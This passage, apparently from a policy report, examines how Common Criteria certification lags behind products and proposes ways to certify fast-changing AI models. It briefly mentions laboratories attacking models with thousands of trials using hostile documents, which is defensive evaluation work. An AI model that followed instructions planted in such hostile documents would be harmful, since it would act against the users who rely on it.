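Fixed tests suit some parts of an AI product, and evaluators' judgement suits others. Permission checks do much the same job in different vendors' products, so fixed tests would work well for them. Testing the model requires a laboratory that can follow up an unexpected weakness, which fixed tests discourage. A profile could set the same failure limit and minimum expert attack time for every vendor, and require evaluators to explain what they tried and why. This would keep the results roughly comparable, although the vendor would still be paying the laboratory that makes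 the judgement.

### How far certificates lag behind products

Profiles can contain old requirements. In 1999, NSA published the profile used to certify Windows 2000, but based it on the December 1985 edition of the Orange Book, when few computers were connected to the internet. More recent profiles also age, and the previous version of the firewall module was in use for almost six years.

Changes to the standard add to the delay. CCUF (2026) reported that the 263 pages of errata made the 2022 edition hard to use in evaluations already under way, and asked for revised texts as early as possible. It also asked for the catalogues of requirements in a machine-readable format, so that authors would not have to copy them by hand. ISO and IEC published the revised edition two months later, but the profiles still need to be updated to match it.

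The schemes also depend on a small number of specialists. In the 2005 financial year, NIAP lost about ten of the validators who check laboratories' work, and each replacement needed one to two years of training. An AI scheme would have to find people who understand both Common Criteria and machine learning.

Patching a flaw can leave a product without a valid certificate. NIAP certified Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and a single later fix, so a company that installed the next security patch was no longer using the certified version. A cautious administrator would have installed that patch within weeks, but sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* gives the certificate's expiry date as September 2012, almost ten years after it was issued.

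Infineon was in a similar position with EUCLEAK. When NinjaLab published the flaw, Infineon already had a patch, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch hadn't yet been evaluated. Customers had to choose between a certified library with a known flaw and a corrected one without a certificate. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security issued new certificates for three Infineon security modules before the end of 2024. The office was then still analysing other products. It said that some could receive updates, while the owners of others might have to manage the risk. Each manufacturer in the supply chain tells the next about a fix, so the device's user may be the last to learn of it.

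Common Criteria has a shorter procedure for small changes, but its record is mixed. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products that had acquired a published vulnerability since certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product, with instructions for users to keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three were public before the product was certified. According to several others, the flaws lay outside the evaluated part of the product, and the reasons are in a document that the public can't see.

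AI products change faster than any of these. In 2026, the leading developers replaced their main models every few months, and sometimes sooner. Suppose a vendor releases a new model every three months, and an evaluation takes six months for the documents and three more for the tests. By the time the certificate comes out, the vendor has released three newer versions. Over the five years that the certificate stays on the public list, the vendor will release about 20.

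Putting each kind of tool in its own module makes requirements faster to write but doesn't shorten testing. Delta evaluation, which covers only what has changed, shortens testing for conventional parts such as the mail connector, but for a new model it would be close to a full evaluation. In both cases, the vendor should have to publish its analysis of the change, because existing maintenance reports leave out so much.

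**Continuous assurance** means the laboratory tests each release as it appears. It suits language models better than chips, because software can run the 10,600 trials with hostile documents without anybody handling a physical device. The laboratory still has to write new attacks for each release.

Frequent testing, like retesting one model repeatedly, gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If 20 successive versions all failed exactly as often as the limit allows, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. The laboratory could reduce this risk by running more trials on each version, or by examining a version more closely when it does noticeably worse than the one before.

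Urgent fixes need a separate rule. If a customer's mail server accepts only the exact version on the certificate, it will block a patch for an attack that criminals are already using. The certification body could approve such a patch for 30 days after a short automated test, while the laboratory completes the full set of tests. It should tell customers that this temporary approval is based on less evidence than a certificate normally requires.
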